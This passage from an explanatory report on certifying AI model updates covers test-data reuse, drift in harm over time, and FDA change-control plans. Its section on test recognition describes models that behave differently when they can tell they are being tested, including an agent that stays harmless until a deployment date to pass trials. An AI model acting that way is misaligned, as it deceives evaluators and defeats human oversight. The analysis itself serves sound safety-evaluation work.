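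In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model, testing them all on the same 100 cases. The first model was already the best possible, so no change could improve it. The developer gave weight to irrelevant variables and went further in whichever direction passed. Each test had a nominal error rate of 10%, with no correction for the number of tests. In 75% of runs, the developer approved at least one inferior model. According to the tests, the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

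That 75% reflects the ordinary accumulation of errors as well as data reuse. Even with fresh data, 50 independent tests, each with a 10% error rate, could pass at least one bad update in up to 99.5% of runs.

The remedy starts by telling the developer only whether each update passed. Each result can then lead to one of two next proposals, so across all possible sequences of results over T rounds, the developer could submit at most 2ᵀ − 1 different updates. Dividing δ among all of them protects against any strategy, including deliberate overfitting. For 50 rounds, δ is divided into about 10¹⁵ shares, but the number of test cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of shares. With δ = 0.05 and an error term of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires one set of about 188,000 cases for all 50 updates, compared with a total of 1.7 million if each update is tested on fresh cases.

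However, the developer has to run every update on all 188,000 cases, which comes to 9.4 million outputs. Reuse therefore saves money if labelled cases are expensive and a computer can score the outputs, as with a diagnostic classifier. It would not be worthwhile for a chatbot if people had to judge every new answer.

Dividing δ equally is also wasteful, and Feng and colleagues recover some of it in two ways. First, they pass an approved update's share of δ on to later tests. This is valid because the guarantee concerns the chance of *at least one* wrong approval. If the approval was right, its share is unused, and if it was wrong, the guarantee has already failed. Second, they allow for the similarity between updates. The developer writes down in advance how they expect to retrain the model, and the closer the actual updates are to that plan, the smaller the correction needs to be.

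In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, a developer who kept retraining on new data got an average of two updates approved with equal shares, 4.5 with passing on the shares, and 5.5 with the written plan also added. The final AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with equal shares. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care data for predicting dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

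Approvals stay valid only if the test set is kept secret. Language model developers usually want to read the harmful answers so they can fix the cause. That is a sensible way to improve a model, but the test cases they have read can no longer count towards approval.

### When conditions change

So far, harm has changed only when the model changed. But the safety proof also assumes that the relation between setting and harm stays fixed, so a change in how people use the model can invalidate an approval even if the model stays the same.

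If harm at any setting can rise by at most r per month, each approval has a calculable lifetime. A setting x', approved on the strength of a test at x, remains within the limit for at least

(h − u(x) − L · d(x, x')) / r months.

On the medical dial, with h = 0.10, L = 0.20 and r = 0.005, the lifetimes are:

| Setting | Evidence | Bound at the time of the test | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
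| 0 | test at 0 | 0.04 | 12 months |
| 0.30 | test at 0.30 | 0.06 | 8 months |
| 0.40 | test at 0.30 | 0.08 | 4 months |
| 0.50 | test at 0.50 | 0.085 | 3 months |
| 0.575 | test at 0.50 | 0.10 | no time at all |

Approvals for the least cautious settings expire first, and a new test renews an approval only if the new bound still leaves some margin. A developer who tests once a year could keep approval only for the setting where the model says little more than "see a doctor".

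Li and colleagues build this reasoning into TVSafeOpt, their version of SafeOpt for harm that changes over time. Before combining old results with new ones, the algorithm widens every old interval by the most that harm could have changed since. It also requires enough room under the limit for one more step of change. The approved set can therefore shrink, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops. A developer would need to decide beforehand what to do then, such as switching the feature off.

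In an artificial example, the starting setting itself became unsafe at times. SafeOpt continued to classify it as safe, while TVSafeOpt detected the danger. Another test simulated a station with three gas compressors, where demand and wear changed over time. TVSafeOpt's approved sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region. TVSafeOpt's total shortfall from the best possible performance was 74.9% larger than SafeOpt's. Its approved sets still contained some unsafe settings, so it improved on SafeOpt without demonstrating strict safety.

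The value of r, like L, has to come from outside the tests. A steady rate also can't describe a sudden event. If someone publishes a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, harm may jump overnight, and an approval with eight months left would no longer be valid. Approvals should therefore end on set dates and also after known events, such as a new jailbreak, a new group of users, or a change to the tools or instructions the model receives.

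Bounding the effect of a change in the mix of inputs does not require a rate. If harm runs from 0 to 1 and the model stays the same, average harm on two populations of inputs differs by at most the total variation distance between them, by the same argument as for two policies. If the bound on average harm is 0.06 and the limit is 0.10, the approval stays valid for any shift of up to 0.04. It would still be valid if, for example, a new kind of request made up 4% of traffic and got a harmful answer every time.

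Monitoring can show that this distance is too large but not that it is small. If the share of questions about drug doses rises from 10% to 16%, the distance is at least 0.06 and the developer needs a new test. If the share stays at 10%, the questions may still have changed in a way that nobody is measuring. Conformal policy control also depends on stable inputs, as discussed earlier.

Changing conditions pose an added problem for rules that compare versions. Feng and colleagues found that BAC still controlled its errors when performance fluctuated but the same version remained better. When which version was better kept changing, bad updates looked good when tested. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the original version would have given 77.3%. They recommend checking that comparisons between versions are reasonably stable before using either BAC or BABR.

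### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Williams and colleagues note that models can generally recognise evaluations as tests. This is harmless in itself, but it means that test results may reflect behaviour that users never see.

The total variation bound indicates how large the gap could be. Everything that might reveal a test is part of the model's input, including the wording, the available tools and the date. If a model is shown tests and real conversations in equal numbers and identifies 90% of them correctly, the distance between the two populations is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Harm in use could then exceed harm under test by 0.8 or more. A real model may be far from this worst case, but the test results can't rule it out.

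Suppose instead that the model mistakes one test case in five for a real conversation. If it behaves in those cases as it does in real use, and harmlessly in the rest, the measured rate of harm is a fifth of the rate in use, so a certified bound of 0.05 is compatible with a true rate of 0.25. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. The developer could correct the estimate by dividing it by the share of tests the model doesn't recognise as tests, but would have to know that share.

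Osogami warns of a harder case in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. An agent might act harmlessly until a date by which developers will have deployed it. If it has access to the date, it can tell a test in June from a conversation in January, even if the two match word for word. Tests with a false date might expose such an agent, but only if it can't tell that the date is false.

Realistic tests reduce the problem, and monitoring real use avoids it, though monitoring finds harm only after it has reached someone. The system could also limit the new model during use by drawing one answer from it, accepting that answer with the probability used in conformal policy control, and otherwise giving an answer from the safe policy. No answer would then be more than β + 1 times as likely as under the safe policy, where β is the cap on the likelihood ratio. If the safe policy's harm is 2% and β is 4,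 harm in use is at most 10%, whatever the new model did in its tests. The 2% must still hold in real use, which is easier to establish for a model with a long record.

### How regulators handle a series of updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets makers of medical AI approve some of their own updates. Its current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application. Such plans are optional, according to FDA slides.

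The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024 version) contains several protections against these problems. It recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last modified version, which guards against bio-creep better than either comparison alone. It says manufacturers should set the acceptance criteria in advance and keep the test data away from the developers. If they plan to reuse the data, they should explain how they will prevent the developers from learning too much about it. They should also explain how newer data will replace old data, so that the tests reflect current patients, and describe the cumulative effect of all the changes.

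The recommendations on performance evaluation include statistical tests for each planned change, but no limit on the chance of error across all of them. The FDA advises including only a limited number of specific changes, but one authorised change can be "retrain on new data", which a manufacturer might repeat every month or even continuously. With a 5% error rate each time, the risk accumulates as in the 50-update example.

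The rule on failed tests leaves another gap. A manufacturer may not release an update that fails, but may test it again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, a second attempt raises the overall chance to nearly 10%, unless the manufacturer allows for the retest when setting the error rate.

The device used for comparison can also change. Many devices reach the US market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. These manufacturers must compare the new device with the existing one as it was before any changes under its plan, which prevents drift within a plan. But once the FDA clears the updated device in a later application, the next device can be compared with that version. Small losses could therefore still add up from one application to the next, though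 the FDA reviews each application.

This approach is spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt predetermined change control plans. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

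Osogami proposes a much looser rule for AI agents, aimed at the risk of human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Regulators would start with a set of "strongly acceptable" behaviours and approve anything within a fixed distance of them, assuming that risk satisfies a Lipschitz condition. After its trial period, a newly approved behaviour would join the set, and regulators could then approve behaviours within the same distance of it. In the simplest version, distance is measured by the number of actions an agent takes without human intervention. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of 1,000 actions are strongly acceptable, agents may take 1,001.

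The proposal includes the expansion step but no statistics for it. It doesn't specify the length of the period, the number of uses or an error rate, and it sets no limit on total errors over repeated extensions. It also has no rule for removing a behaviour when conditions change. Osogami presents it as a baseline for further research and says its assumptions need empirical checking.

Those checks would be very demanding. After a thousand independent uses without a catastrophe, developers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3% per use. To show that it is below one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion such uses. The evidence also has to cover *all* shorter sequences, and just ten possible actions can form a million sequences of six. An agent that waits until a particular date to cause harm would pass any trial that ended before that date.
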